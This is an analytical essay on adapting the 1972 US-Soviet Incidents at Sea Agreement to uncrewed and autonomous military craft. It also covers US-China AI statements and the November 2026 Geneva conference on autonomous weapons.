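In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some ships collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires ships to follow the international collision regulations and keep well clear of each other. Ships may not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Aircraft may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side normally announces dangerous exercises three to five days ahead.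 After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, and officers meet every year to review complaints.

The agreement does not limit how many ships either navy has or where they sail. It needs no inspectors because crews can see and photograph violations, and officers can deal with them at the annual meeting before they become political disputes. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions fewer and less serious, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

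Agreements of this kind are confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arms. They work less well when a government wants a confrontation. India and China had agreements to limit forces along their border, but their troops fought there in 2020 and several died. Shugart thinks the agreements may still have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers used clubs and fists instead of guns.

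On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024) argues in the CNAS report *Uncrewed but Confident* that the pilot's conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But he doubts that an agreement covering drones would have prevented the collision, since a state can violate an agreement whenever it sees an advantage.

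### Adapting the agreement to autonomous craft

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The main difficulty is that the 1972 agreement relies on captains to judge what "well clear" means in fog or a narrow strait, and software would have to be given a specific distance. The two countries discussed fixed distances but never agreed on any.

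A distance rule can give people time to intervene. Two uncrewed ships heading towards each other at 15 knots each close the last 2 km in about 130 seconds, so an operator who receives an alarm at that distance may be able to take over the decision. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 250 metres per second each cover the same 2 km in four seconds. They would need to be 60 km apart to give an operator two minutes, which is impractical in crowded airspace, so the software would have to turn the aircraft away by itself.

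Existing agreements between the United States and China have more basic gaps. Shugart reads the definitions in their 2014 memorandum on encounters as excluding uncrewed warships. The memorandum instructs commanders not to shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but does not prohibit blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many Pacific navies follow, also excludes uncrewed vessels. An uncrewed vessel cannot follow some rules of the sea as written, such as keeping a lookout on board. These gaps can matter in practice. In December 2016 a Chinese navy boat seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it only after five days of protests.

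Shugart would have the United States, preferably joined by allies, first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, and then negotiate small amendments with China. A fuller agreement could then set radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach an uncrewed craft's operator, forbid blinding the craft's navigation sensors, and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. It could also include a signal that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning its owner no longer controls it, and areas where both sides would send only unarmed craft during a crisis.

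The distress signal could be particularly useful because it would come before any damage. By announcing that it has lost control of a drone, a navy gives its rival a reason not to treat the drone's next move as hostile. However, the rival may then sink or capture the drone, which gives the owner a reason to stay silent. A state could also send a false signal to excuse an intrusion.

Shugart recommends basing an agreement on things a rival can check, such as a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, whether it follows the rules in routine encounters and, for some craft, whether it carries weapons. A rival cannot readily tell whether a person or software is steering the craft, or when its software will open fire. The agreement would therefore cover how autonomous weapons behave in encounters without limiting their autonomy. Shugart's proposed nuclear ban does not meet his own standard,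 because he lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things that are hard to verify.

### Following the rules alone

The Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution tested Shugart's options in a tabletop wargame. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years in the future. The United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China refused them or later broke them.

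Shugart gives three reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China and set the terms of later talks. And predictable behavior by American craft would reduce accidents even if Chinese craft were unpredictable.

The last reason is the strongest, and it does not depend on the wargame. Assume that in each encounter each side's craft has a 1% chance of doing something dangerous, and that good rules would reduce this to zero for the side that follows them. Over 100 encounters, there would be an average of two dangerous incidents if neither side followed the rules and one if only the United States did. The chance of at least one incident would fall from 87% to 63%. That is a worthwhile improvement for a measure that needs no agreement, but an incident would still be more likely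 than not.

Predictable behaviour also carries a risk. If American drones always turn away at 2 km, Chinese ships can push them out of an area by sailing towards them. Shugart notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it reacts. The United States could reduce this risk by publishing its rules for avoiding collisions but keeping its conditions for self-defence secret.

Shugart expects that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a full crisis, partly because they may want to attack each other's drones. He calls such attacks a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, since a government can show resolve by destroying a machine without killing anyone. His rules would prohibit these attacks in normal times, so he proposes letting either side suspend all the rules except the nuclear ban. This makes an agreement easier to accept, but the rules may not apply when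 an accident would be most dangerous. A formal notice of suspension would at least warn the other side to keep its crews away.

### American and Chinese statements in 2026

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

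US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. By contrast, after a meeting in November 2024, both governments' written accounts said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

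Even if put in writing, Bessent's version would settle little, because a general who orders an operation and an operator who approves each shot would both count as involved. Neither government would have to change a weapon to comply, and neither could check whether the other was complying.

The incident channel could be more useful if it connected people who know what their weapons are doing. After a misfire, a government could use it to say which craft it had grounded and where the rest were. Even then, an exchange would take hours at best, and only if the other side answered. In February 2023, just after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defense secretary. Shugart writes that Chinese officials tend to treat such links as a reward for good behaviour, while American officials value them most when relations are bad. India and Pakistan, by contrast,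 kept talking during their May 2025 conflict, and their military chiefs of operations agreed on a ceasefire over an existing hotline.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held its review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Jurist reports that the 128 member states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not authorise negotiations on a treaty. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is finished.

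Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. A majority argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests a firmer majority than Jurist's description of the same count, which includes states that are only open to negotiating such an instrument. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must weigh defence interests alongside humanitarian concerns. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

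The conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

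Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue such rules elsewhere. A precedent supports Thöni's view. In 2002 the same convention's members agreed to work on an "instrument" on unexploded munitions without settling its legal form, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate included the word "negotiate". Russia objected to the word this time, which suggests that it does not want the same outcome.

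Treaty supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as other states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could agree on stricter rules, but probably without Russia or the United States. The mine treaty also shows that fear of war can weaken a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from it in 2025 and early 2026 because of the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would also leave, although under the treaty a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends.

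One advantage of a binding protocol over an incidents agreement is that states would write it for use in war. If it limited how long and how widely a weapon may search, engineers could build those limits into the weapon, where they would work within seconds. Governments would still have trouble checking each other's limits unless they agreed to share launch records.

### How the measures compare

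| Measure | Can rivals see compliance? | How fast does it work? | Would it survive the start of war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | They can read the text but not the reviews | Years ahead, through design | Officials can waive most of the senior review |
| Firing states | No | Minutes to change; seconds once in force | Yes, though commanders will loosen them |
| Work's principles | No | Before launch, and in investigations afterwards | Probably, if training has made them routine |
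| Autonomy only for defence against machines | They can see range and position but not software | Seconds | Doubtful if jamming makes attack drones useless |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Yes, in encounters | Seconds for rules in software; months for complaints | Probably not between the states at war |
| Unilateral rules for encounters | Yes, in encounters | Seconds | The state can suspend them at will |
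| US-China incident channel | Each side knows whether the other answers | Hours or days | Uncertain; India and Pakistan kept theirs |
| Instrument from Geneva | Hardly, without records or inspections | Years to agree; seconds if engineers build it in | It would apply in war, but states could stay out or leave |

Rules for encounters could still matter after a war has begun, because autonomous weapons would keep meeting ships from countries that are not fighting. In a war over Taiwan, American and Chinese drones might share the South China Sea with Indonesian and Malaysian patrol vessels. A published minimum distance and a working radio frequency would help those crews stay clear, and could prevent a mistaken attack that draws another country into the war.
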